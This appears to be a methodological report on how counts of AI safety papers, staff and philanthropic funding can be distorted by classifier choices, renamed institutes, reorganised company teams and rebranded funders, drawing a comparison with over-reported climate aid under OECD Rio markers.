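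The keyword counts also vary in ways that are hard to explain. From 2023 to 2024, the share of papers on responsible AI fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML, although the two conferences publish similar research. The number of 2024 papers credited to American authors rose from 669 in the 2025 edition to 788 in the 2026 edition, although the total for that year stayed at 1,278. Stanford HAI may have changed how it assigns papers to countries without changing how it finds them, but this is worth checking before combining figures from the two editions.

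### What a wider definition does

Researchers can also combine keywords with a language model. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They wrote 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and filtering by these left 11,831 papers. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether safety or ethics was the main topic of each remaining paper, which left 6,442. Filtering by keyword first means the model doesn't have to read most of the collection, but it also excludes any relevant paper that contains none of the keywords.

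Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers (their recall) but had a false-positive rate of 41.3%. Recall would probably be lower on papers from other sources, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys of the field that had supplied the keywords. The false-positive rate must also have been far lower in the full collection, because only 11.6% of all papers passed the keyword filter.

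The model's decisions were more reliable. Two people checked 120 of them. They agreed with each other on 111, and the model agreed with one person on 109 and with the other on 113. But all 120 papers had passed the keyword filter, so the check could not show what the keywords had missed.

Roytburg and Miller defined safety as making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved, which covers much ordinary engineering. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of these safety papers to their own collection. Their classifier put only 27% of them under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning, including papers that use "safe" for cautious methods of learning by trial and error. The two teams agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the matched papers fell in the same class. The meaning of "safety" is less settled, so a count of safety papers can depend more on the definition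 chosen than on mistakes in applying it.

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide. ETO trained a classifier to find AI safety research, which it defines as work on making AI systems perform "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, and applied it to journal articles, conference papers and preprints (papers posted before peer review). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research, and that the yearly number grew by 312%. Growth was especially strong in 2023, a year before the jump at the conferences, perhaps because preprints come out sooner.

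A wide definition can also obscure rapid growth in a narrower field. ETO found that the number of articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and the number with Chinese authors by 365%. Over the same years, the number of safety papers in the tracker rose from 9 to 370. ETO's definition includes a large body of older work on reliability, so a sudden rise in research on advanced models has less effect on its total.

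### How few papers address catastrophic risk directly

Using the classifiers to measure work on catastrophic risk would overstate the amount, because most of the papers they accept are not directly about catastrophes.

| Subject of safety papers | Three conferences, 2019–26 | Ten conferences, 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
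| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| These four together | 101 (4.3%) | 28 (1.3%) |
| Supporting work | 1,164 (50%) | 1,078 (49%) |
| Everything else | 1,063 (46%) | 1,076 (49%) |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Supporting work means six subjects that plausibly help against misuse or loss of control: alignment training, red-teaming, safeguards, monitoring, the supervision of systems that people can't easily check, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Interpretability is the largest part of everything else. One could argue for counting it as supporting work, since it may one day help detect deception, and doing so would greatly increase the supporting total in both columns.

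The two projects agree closely on the proportion of supporting work but differ by a factor of three on the four direct subjects. Part of the difference comes from the years covered. The tracker includes 2026, when it found over 40% of its safety papers, and subjects such as scheming and dangerous-capability evaluation barely existed at these conferences in the early years. The categories also differ, because Silva and Oduro have separate subjects for general tests of harmful behaviour and for audits, with 104 papers between them, and the tracker has neither. Its model may have classified some of those tests under dangerous capabilities, which has so few papers that a small change in the category's boundary can double the count.

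Neither project has a subject for AI-assisted hacking, although severe cyberattacks are one of the three dangers in the function rule. Papers about them may be filed under dangerous-capability evaluations or red-teaming, or may appear at computer-security conferences that neither project covers. The supporting work, by contrast, includes papers unrelated to catastrophic risk, because an attempt to make a chatbot insult people counts as red-teaming just as an attempt to make it explain how to grow a virus does.

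These totals are therefore better for showing a trend than for measuring a level. The tracker's makers considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged relevance badly and that even people could disagree about it. An analyst counting catastrophic-risk papers would do better to have people read the few hundred papers in the most relevant subjects than to rely on another automatic score.

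### New research or a new name

A research group's name doesn't affect whether a classifier counts its papers, but relabelling the research might. If machine-learning researchers kept doing the same work after 2023 but began to describe it as safety, the classifier would count their papers because of the new descriptions. So the jump from 2023 to 2024 could come from new research, relabelling, or both.

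The mix of safety papers changed, which suggests that much of the research was new rather than relabelled. In Silva and Oduro's study, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and restraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect this shift to the spread of chatbots. The timing fits, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and research begun in response would have reached conferences in 2023 and 2024. If few people had written about jailbreaking chatbots before then, researchers had little older work on the subject to relabel.

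But the classifier's rules also counted some familiar research as safety research. Silva and Oduro count an attack on a narrow image-recognition model as reliability and an attack on a large language model as safety. A researcher who had spent years fooling image classifiers and switched to chatbots in 2023 would therefore enter the safety count, perhaps with much the same methods. The object of study did change, so this is not strictly relabelling, but the researcher has not newly decided to work on catastrophic risk either.

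Stanford HAI's keyword count offers a rough check on this kind of movement. Its security and safety terms cover attacks on both kinds of model, so a researcher who moved from one to the other would have stayed in the count. If such moves explained the whole boom, the count should have grown about as fast as the conferences, which accepted roughly 35% more papers in 2024. The count grew by 89%, so some of the growth must have come from outside that older research. However, the list includes the word "safety", so the count would also have picked up papers whose authors had just started using the word.

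Silva and Oduro's study gives some evidence against widespread superficial relabelling. If researchers had merely added a sentence about safety to ordinary papers, the share of candidate papers in which safety was a side note should have risen. But the share of papers that passed the second stage stayed about 1.5 percentage points below the share that entered it, even as both rose. This implies that side notes fell from roughly half of the candidates in 2023 to about a fifth in 2025. The second stage would still pass a relabelled paper if its abstract presented safety as the main purpose of the work.

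People without visible ties to the established field wrote most of the added papers. The tracker's makers searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. They found one in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the drop. It's unclear from this search whether the newcomers are students starting on a new subject or established researchers renaming an old one.

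Research on "safetywashing" by Ren and colleagues (2024) adds another reason for caution, because it asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure progress in safety at all. Silva and Oduro tried to keep ordinary progress out of their count by classifying general gains in reliability separately, but that helps only when the abstract makes the difference clear. Of the safety papers they counted, 94% rely on automated measurements of models. Nobody knows how many of those measurements track general ability, so there is no sound way yet to subtract such papers from the total.

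Existing data could provide better evidence. The tracker's makers have published the class of every paper, so an analyst could check whether the reliability class shrank as the safety class grew, which would suggest that work had moved between them. The analyst could also sample authors who published their first safety paper in 2024 and read what they had published in 2021 and 2022. A third test would be to delete the sentences in each abstract that explain why the research matters, then run the classifier again on the methods and results alone. If many more papers from 2024 than from 2022 dropped out of the safety class, changes in presentation would explain part of the growth.

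Until someone does this, any number for the relabelled share would be a guess. The evidence so far suggests a real shift towards studying the dangers of large language models, and much of this work comes from people who had studied similar problems in older systems. It does not show that work on weapons or loss of control grew at the same rate.

### Where the classifiers are weakest

Authors write abstracts partly to persuade reviewers, so abstracts follow fashion as the names of institutes do, though less crudely. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their figures describe what researchers in each field choose to put forward. A paper that discussed biological weapons at length would not be counted if its abstract left them out.

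Borderline subjects also make papers harder to count. Silva and Oduro's model had to classify interpretability work as safety if it gave general insight into how models work, even if it studied only a toy model, and as ethics if it explained a decision to the people affected. It had to classify privacy-preserving training as ethics but extracting private data from a language model as safety. These rules are reasonable, but other reasonable rules were possible. If borderline papers became more or less common over time, the choice of rule affects the growth rate as well as the count.

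Silva and Oduro tested their labels by having a model from another family, Google's Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper concerned ethics or safety, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the study. The second result is the weakest, because most candidates pass that test and two models would often agree by chance.

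Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the second test it was only 0.46. Since the models agreed on 85% of papers, this implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance and gained 13 of the remaining 28 percentage points. Silva and Oduro note that kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, and a measure less sensitive to this was 0.79.

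One of the authors then judged the cases in which the models disagreed. This reader agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on whether the concern was central, but in only 12 of 30 on whether to keep a paper at the first stage. In the other 18, the original model had kept papers it should have dropped. Silva and Oduro had wanted the first stage to err in this direction, and the second stage exists to correct such errors. But the check relied on one reader and left out papers on which both models made the same mistake. It also combined papers from all years, so it can't show whether the classifier was equally accurate in 2023 and 2024.

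Both projects also leave out much of the relevant work. They cover only the main programmes of conferences, and the conferences in the tracker accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. Workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts don't count. Silva and Oduro also excluded NeurIPS's separate track for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. The tracker seems to have excluded it too, since its totals for the same conferences are almost identical to theirs. Reports by the British and American institutes are missing unless a conference also accepted them. Control and dangerous-capability testing rely heavily on such reports, so the conference figures probably undercount work in these areas seriously.

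### Checking a classifier year by year

People can check the classifier by labelling a separate sample of papers from each year. A single sample from all years would show only its average accuracy, and a change in accuracy over time could distort the measured trend.

The analyst should finalize the definition and the rules for borderline cases before anyone sees the results. For each year, the analyst then draws one random sample from the papers the classifier accepted and another from those it rejected. Before giving the papers to readers, the analyst removes the dates, the authors' names and the classifier's verdict, and replaces the names of AI models with a general phrase, since a mention of GPT-4 would reveal the year. Two readers label each paper separately, and a third settles disagreements.

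Readers check a sample of accepted papers to estimate the classifier's precision and a sample of rejected papers to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. In an invented example, the classifier accepts 600 of a year's 14,500 papers. Readers find that 85% of the accepted sample is relevant, which gives 510 relevant papers. They also find 2 relevant papers in a sample of 500 from the 13,900 rejected papers. At that rate, the classifier missed about 56, so the corrected total is about 566.

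The second estimate is very uncertain. Finding 2 papers in 500 is compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.1% and 1.4%, or between 15 and 200 missed papers. Reading thousands more rejected papers would narrow the range but would take a long time. A faster method is to sample heavily from classes where mistakes are most likely, such as reliability, and lightly from general machine learning, then weight each sample by the size of its class.

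The readers should read the full text of some papers as well as the abstract. Some abstracts may describe safety research that the paper doesn't contain. If this is more common in 2024 than in 2022, the difference gives an estimate of how far presentation has inflated the count. The analyst should also keep the labelled papers out of the classifier's instructions, because testing a model on papers whose labels it was given makes it look more accurate than it is.

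These samples can be small and still test the main result. Suppose readers accept 85% of the papers that Silva and Oduro's classifier called safety in 2023. If the classifier missed the same proportion of safety papers in both years, the rise in safety's share would disappear only if readers' acceptance rate fell to about 32% for the 2024 papers. A hundred papers from each year would be enough to detect a drop that large.

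## Counting people, organisations and grants

Conference papers leave out most policy work and confidential testing, so an analyst also needs to count the people who work on AI risk and the money that funds them. Nobody keeps an official register of either. The available figures come from volunteers' lists of organisations, searches of online staff profiles and funders' own records, and name changes can distort all of them.

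### How a headcount is made

To make a headcount, an analyst lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) at each do relevant work, and adds up the estimates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) used this method to estimate that the field grew from about 400 FTE in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025. It estimated that technical research grew from 300 to 600 FTE, and other work, such as policy and advocacy, from 100 to 500.

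McAleese found many of the organisations with Google searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The final figure for each was "an intuitive guess". For organisations with broader interests, McAleese also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

The largest technical entries are the UK institute with 50 FTE, Anthropic with 40, the model-testing organisation METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. The non-technical entries include the European AI Office with 50 FTE, the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40, and the UK institute again, with another 25 for governance work.

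The first version of the list had 620 technical FTE at active organisations and 489 non-technical FTE, or 1,109 in all. McAleese later corrected the totals to 604 and 500, or 1,104 in all. The itemised table of non-technical organisations still adds up to 489, so it's unclear where the extra 11 work.

The list also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which kept its name but changed its work. It appears twice, as a technical research group of 10 that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group of 5 founded that year. A count based only on names would have missed the change.

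### Recounting the list

McAleese kept both renamed government institutes on the list. The UK institute is the largest organisation listed, with 75 FTE across two entries, and the US institute has 10. The UK figure may be low, since the institute officially had over 100 technical staff by early 2026.

Suppose someone else does the count and leaves out both institutes because they no longer call themselves AI safety institutes. The 2025 total would fall by 85, to 1,019. The 2022 total would stay at 400 because neither institute existed then, so average annual growth would drop from 40% to 37%.

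The error is larger over a single year, because both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. If the field had been growing by 40% a year, it would have had about 787 FTE in 2024. A rise from 787 to 1,019 would look like 29% growth, so the name changes would hide more than a quarter of that year's increase.

This way of counting is still fairly generous, because most organisations on the list never had "safety" in their names. Only about 65 of the 1,093 active FTE in the itemised tables work at bodies whose current names contain the word. A rule that counted only those bodies would exclude METR and Anthropic as well as the two institutes.

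Readers can also check the list for ordinary mistakes. The first version included Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. After a commenter noticed, McAleese replaced both with a single entry of 30. Someone who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed at 25 FTE, said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese accepted that 25 might be too high.

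| Change to the corrected list | FTE in 2025 | Yearly growth from 400 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,104 | 40% |
| Remove the two renamed institutes | 1,019 | 37% |
| Put back the 20 extra FTE at Apart Research | 1,124 | 41% |
| Count a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre | 1,085 | 39% |

Other commenters thought the list undercounted some groups. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the center had about 18 technical FTE, where the list had 10. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, where the list had 30. These two corrections would add 18 FTE and the Leverhulme Centre correction would remove 19, so the total would hardly change, but the technical share would rise.

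### The trouble with the 2022 figure

The starting figure is a much larger source of uncertainty than any of these corrections. McAleese based the 2022 estimate on an earlier list and later found more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022. Comparing the two published totals therefore counts some older organisations as growth.

One remedy is to use the 2025 list for both years, but this requires assuming how large each organisation was in 2022. For the graphs in the 2025 post, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. Applying this assumption to the itemised tables gives about 680 FTE in 2022 and growth of 17% a year. In the 2022 post, McAleese assumed instead that each organisation began with one person and grew evenly. That assumption gives about 320 FTE in 2022 and growth of about 50% a year.

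Neither assumption is realistic. If organisations had always been their current size, Google DeepMind would have had 30 safety researchers when it was founded in 2010. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI, while McAleese's graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that the graph's numbers were too high. Assuming steady growth from one person would also be wrong for an organisation that hired quickly and then stopped growing.

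The field probably grew substantially, since about 440 of the FTE on the itemised list are at organisations founded after 2022. The growth rate is much less certain. Changing the assumption about past staffing moves it by more than 30 percentage points, while removing the renamed institutes moves it by less than four. To get a reliable trend, an analyst should estimate each organisation's staff separately for each year and revise the earlier years whenever they find an organisation they had missed.

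### People outside AI safety organisations

A commenter who works in academic AI safety research objected that the post measured only "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". This left out many people who do the work elsewhere, he argued, some of whom spend nearly all their time on it without calling it AI safety. He also thought the list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that used the label openly.

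McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who divides their time between new alignment methods and ordinary tests of language models. Such a researcher might describe their field as language models and would not be on the list. McAleese suggested adding an "other" category to the estimate. This would help with the total, but someone would still have to find these people or estimate their number.

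The list of established organisations may understate the field's recent growth. A much smaller share of safety papers had visible ties to the established field in 2026 than in 2019, which suggests that the list now covers a smaller share of the research. Its growth rate would be right only if it missed the same proportion of the field every year. The change in the papers doesn't show how many FTE are missing, because many of the newer authors may spend only part of their time on safety.

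Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. The 2022 version listed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 version listed more than 100 for the same year. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese kept adding previously missed people in later versions, the current figure of 604 technical FTE might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2, which would put the actual number at about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the list had grown longer but that the new assumption about past staffing had also raised the older figures. Only the longer list is evidence of missing people, so the commenter's estimate is probably too high.

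Nobody seems to have published a full update for 2026. Anyone who does will have to decide how to treat training fellowships, which may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year. If each fellow spends three months on full-time research, they would supply 500 to 625 FTE, about half of McAleese's total. Counting them in 2026 after leaving them out in 2025 would make the field appear to grow by about half, even if nothing else had changed.

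### Safety staff inside AI companies

Companies are especially hard to count because they rarely publish how many people work on safety. McAleese estimated the numbers from research agendas and published work, and limited the technical list to teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The itemised tables list 25 full-time equivalents at OpenAI, 40 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, for a total of 105. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind figures include governance staff.

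When the companies declined to provide figures on their safety staff, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai for an estimate, which it based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. According to the full column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, about 3% of the companies' estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

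Glass.ai counted more broadly than McAleese. It included people who keep AI tools secure or stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis, as well as temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for finding faults). It also covered xAI, which isn't on McAleese's list. These differences may explain much of the gap between 105 and 373. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Glass.ai's would raise the 2025 total to about 1,370 and the apparent growth since 2022 to about 51% a year, but part of that growth would come from comparing a broad count in 2025 with a narrow one in 2022.

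OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic thought even the broader estimate was too low, while xAI did not respond to Olson's questions. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose daily work is reducing AI risk, because safety was part of all its key teams. That is plausible, since an engineer who builds defences against misuse may belong to a product team. But Anthropic gave no alternative figure, so outsiders can't check the claim. A company could also describe almost any engineer as partly responsible for safety, and a count that accepted that description would not be useful.

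### When a company team disappears from the chart

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several times in 2026. Early in the year it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's aim of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Under a rule that strictly classifies teams by what they do, the team might never have counted as catastrophic-risk work, despite having "alignment" in its name.

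OpenAI's Preparedness team is a clearer case, because it assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biology and hacking. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. TNW and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) both reported that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

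The newspaper and the company disagree about whether the team still exists, but both describe people working on the same dangers. A count of teams would fall by one or stay the same, depending on which account the counter believed. A function rule would measure how much time each person still spends on those dangers. If a team of 20 moves into several product teams and each member now spends 70% of their time on catastrophic risk, the effort falls from 20 FTE to 14. A count by team name would fall to zero, and a count of the team's former members would stay at 20.

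Moving the staff could also have effects that an FTE count would not show. Their work could become more effective because they would be closer to the engineers who build the models, or it could become easier to overlook a danger that no single team is responsible for.

Job titles are no more reliable. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the departing head of safety's role. Someone counting positions from that report would have recorded the end of this one, but in August OpenAI was still using the title "head of safety", now for Jain.

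In March 2026, Anthropic merged its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do, with its Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams to form the Anthropic Institute. The new institute had about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

A count based on the word "safety" in team names would miss the institute, though it includes the Frontier Red Team, whose work is close to catastrophic risk. Counting the institute as a new organisation with 30 safety staff would wrongly include people who study jobs and the economy, and might count others twice, since they may already be in the figure for Anthropic. Avoiding both errors requires the number of people from each original team, which neither the announcement nor the press report gives.

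### When a funder changes its name

Renaming a funder can distort the data more than renaming an institute, because one funder, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so an analyst who follows only the old name would miss most of that money after the change.

The funder began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent as Open Philanthropy in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, and said that its mission remained the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It said it wanted to show that it worked with many donors and to avoid being confused with better-known organisations (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*,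 2025). The renaming was therefore unrelated to the political quarrel over "AI safety".

The AI programme changed its name too. It appears as Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* in March 2025, and as a fund called "Navigating Transformative AI" in a copy of Coefficient Giving's website that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. Searching programme names for "safety" would have missed both. Searching for "risks" would have found only the first, although the fund's page still describes serious risks from misuse, accidents and loss of control.

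Coefficient Giving also changed how it presents its grants. Its programmes used to share a central database, but each fund now has its own page with its own selection of featured grants. An analyst who compared the full database from 2024 with the featured grants from 2026 might see a fall in funding that never happened.

Funders also change their programmes, and a list of names is then not enough to link the old and new records. In 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund with a new team. It said the two funds' scopes had "substantial, but not exact, overlap". According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund mainly aims to reduce global catastrophic risks from advanced AI and usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

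The new fund's first year should be compared only with those grants from the old fund's last year that would have fit the new fund's remit. If 70% of the old fund's money that year would have qualified, for example, only that 70% should be counted. Treating the new fund as a continuation of the old one would ignore the change in scope, and treating it as entirely new would exaggerate growth.

### Tying old records to new ones

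The first step is to make a table that lists each funder and programme's old name, new name, date of the change and any known difference in scope. This would put Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving in one series, but keep the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor separate until someone has compared their grants.

The next step is to match individual grants. A June 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's old grants table lists each grant's title, recipient, programme, amount and date. An analyst can look for the same combination in newer records and give each matched pair a number that will stay the same if the funder changes its name again.

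A title alone isn't enough to identify a grant. One grant in the old table, to the organisation SeedAI, is for "General Support", a title that could apply to many grants and to several payments to the same recipient. The amount and date help to tell these apart. Rounding can make amounts differ slightly between records, so near matches need checking by hand.

Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists a $713,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made in February 2024 for work on managing AI risks. The entry carries the new fund's name, which first appeared more than a year later, but its description still assigns the grant to "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Someone who added up the grants listed under each programme name would count this one twice.

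The description also mentions a separate grant to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work. An analyst who matched the records by subject alone might mistake the two grants for one. Checking the recipient as well prevents this.

Once the records match, the analyst should keep the old and new programme names beside each grant and add a third category for what the grant pays for. The old AI programme included $37,000 for SecureBio to improve tests of AI models and $500,000 for a leadership training programme at Speculative Technologies. Counting by programme includes both grants in full, while counting by what each grant pays for would probably include the SecureBio grant, depending on what the tests measure. The analyst would need more information to decide whether the leadership training counts.

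The same table of names is useful for counting people. McAleese lists Open Philanthropy with 15 FTE, since it still had that name in September 2025. Anyone who adds Coefficient Giving, its new name, to an updated list without removing Open Philanthropy will count the same staff twice.

### What the funding totals include

The available totals have different scopes and cover different periods.

| Programme or fund | Published total | What the total includes |
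|---|---|---|
| Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Over $450 million in more than 310 grants by March 2025 | Grants that Open Philanthropy assigned to this programme since it began |
| Navigating Transformative AI | More than 480 grants by March 2026, with no dollar total | Grants under the new fund's name, apparently including older ones |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million in more than 820 grants from 2017 to 2026 | All the fund's grants, whatever their subject |

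The first total, $450 million, is the best available dollar figure for the largest funder's AI programme, but it is cumulative, so treating it as spending for 2025 would greatly exaggerate that year's funding. It could also leave out relevant work that Open Philanthropy funded through other programmes. The menu in its *Request for proposals* lists capacity building for global catastrophic risks, biosecurity and forecasting separately, so a grant to train AI safety researchers might have come under capacity building, and one for defences against AI-designed viruses under biosecurity.

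The number of AI grants on the funder's website rose from more than 310 to more than 480 in a year. If all the additional grants were new, the funder made more than half as many grants that year as in the programme's entire previous history. An expanding funder could do that, but the new fund may also have absorbed older grants from other programmes, such as capacity building. An analyst could check whether the 2025 table lists any of the fund's current grants under another programme.

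Adding the two figures would give 790 grants, which is almost certainly far too many. If the new figure includes all the earlier grants, the correct number is 480 and the sum is about 65% too high. Counting every grant from Coefficient Giving would overstate the total even more, because the funder supports many other causes. Longterm Wiki lists more than 2,600 Coefficient Giving grants, including one to assess air-quality work and another for housing advocacy in Washington.

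Counting grants instead of dollars would give the Long-Term Future Fund much more weight than its share of the money. The fund made more grants than either version of Coefficient Giving's AI programme, but its average grant was about $43,000, compared with about $1.5 million under the old Open Philanthropy programme.

An analyst who adds up funders' totals can also count the same dollar twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller fund and again when that fund gives it to a researcher. The Transformative AI Fund started with a seed grant of about $1 million. If that money came from a funder already in the series, the analyst should count either the seed grant or the grants it pays for, not both.

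AI safety philanthropy probably comes to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but there seems to be no itemised worldwide total for 2026 with a clear rule for what it includes. Until someone publishes one, the safest yearly series would use the matched grants of a fixed group of funders, with multi-year grants spread over the years they cover.

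## How large such distortions have been in climate aid and science grants

Nobody has yet measured how much of the change in counts of AI safety work comes from relabeling. The evidence on climate change is better. Governments wanted credit for climate aid, and researchers have reread thousands of the projects that governments reported as such. In American science, the label became a liability, and researchers began to leave "climate change" out of grants with publicly searchable summaries.

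### How governments mark aid as climate-related

Donor governments report their aid projects to an OECD database every year. For each project, officials record whether it serves certain environmental aims, using codes called Rio markers after the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. According to the OECD's handbook for these officials, *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a project scores 2, or "principal", if the donor would not have funded it without the environmental aim. It scores 1, or "significant", if it has another main purpose but the donor designed or adjusted it to serve the environmental aim as well. A score of 0 means officials checked and found no such aim, and a blank means nobody checked.

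The climate marker originally covered mitigation (reducing greenhouse gases). In 2009 the donor countries added a marker for adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change).

A marker applies to a project's full value, so a $50 million road with $5 million of flood protection can count as $50 million of adaptation aid. The OECD therefore calls the data descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. But in 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, and most of them start from the markers when they report their contributions. Many count only a fraction of the value of "significant" projects, and each country chooses its own fraction.

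### What researchers found when they reread the projects

Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked 636,962 projects that 21 donor countries had reported for 1995 to 2008. They searched the project descriptions for keywords, read the tens of thousands of matches, and rejected most of them because the keyword was unrelated to climate policy. They then reread 8,854 projects that donors had marked as climate-related but their search had not confirmed, to avoid faulting donors merely because a keyword was missing.

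Donors had marked 10,414 projects as climate-related. Only 4,321 of these were clearly related to climate change, and another 2,867 had descriptions too brief to judge. The remaining 3,226, or 31%, clearly had no connection with it. They included a festival of love films funded by Belgium and a tobacco control project funded by New Zealand.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa also found 12,238 relevant projects that donors had not marked. Because of these omissions, the donors' total was 37% too low if both mitigation and adaptation are counted, even though it included projects that did not belong. But the marker officially covered only mitigation at the time. Under that definition, 6,052 projects were relevant, so the donors' total was 72% too high.

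The errors correlated to some extent with politics in the donor country. For each extra percentage point of seats that green parties held in a donor's parliament, the share of projects marked as climate-related was about 0.1 points higher, after controlling for what the projects were about. Donors marked only 1.6% of all projects, so this effect is larger than it sounds. Michaelowa and Michaelowa suggest that governments with environmentally minded voters had more to gain from looking active. They also blame haste and confusion about the definition.

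The OECD objected that keywords could not capture such varied work and that donors often knew more about a project than its published description revealed. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, answered the first objection by reading the descriptions of all of the roughly 5,200 projects that donors had marked for adaptation in 2012. They confirmed 25% as adaptation projects, rejected 66%, including the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue, and could not classify the rest. The confirmed projects accounted for $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion donors had reported. Most of the rejected projects apparently served some other environmental purpose, so officials may have treated any environmental project as climate work.

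The OECD's second objection still applied. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (Borst, Wencker and Niekler, 2022) tested it by training a classifier on the 2012 verdicts and running it on 46,280 marked projects from five large donors. The classifier gave 75% of the projects a lower score than the donor had. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because a classifier trained on strict verdicts will also be strict.

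Borst and colleagues then compared the classifier's verdicts with those of experts who had checked 117 projects, using much fuller documents, for *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2021), a report by the international charity CARE. The experts thought donors had overstated the climate aim in 22% of the projects, while the classifier put the figure at 54%. Borst and colleagues estimated that the classifier's rate should be multiplied by 0.43, which is its precision divided by its recall. This reduced the 75% to 32%. Because the experts had checked so few projects, the true figure could be from 20% to 48%.

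Two other recounts gave results close to the strict ones. In a 2012 recount for the environmental group Germanwatch, Junghans and Harmeling searched for keywords and then read the matches. Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022) describes a classifier trained on 1,500 projects and applied to 2.7 million descriptions.

| Recount | What donors had marked | Method | Share not confirmed |
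|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 10,414 projects, 1995–2008 | Keywords, then reading | 31% irrelevant, 28% unclear |
| Germanwatch | 6,107 projects, 2010 | Keywords, then reading | 65% |
| Weikmans and colleagues | About 5,200 projects, 2012 | Reading every description | 66% irrelevant, 8% unclear |
| Climate Change AI | Climate aid, 2016–19 | Classifier | 64% of the money |
| Borst and colleagues, uncorrected | 46,280 projects, 2010–19 | Classifier | 75% |
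| Borst and colleagues, corrected | The same projects | Classifier adjusted to expert verdicts | 32% |

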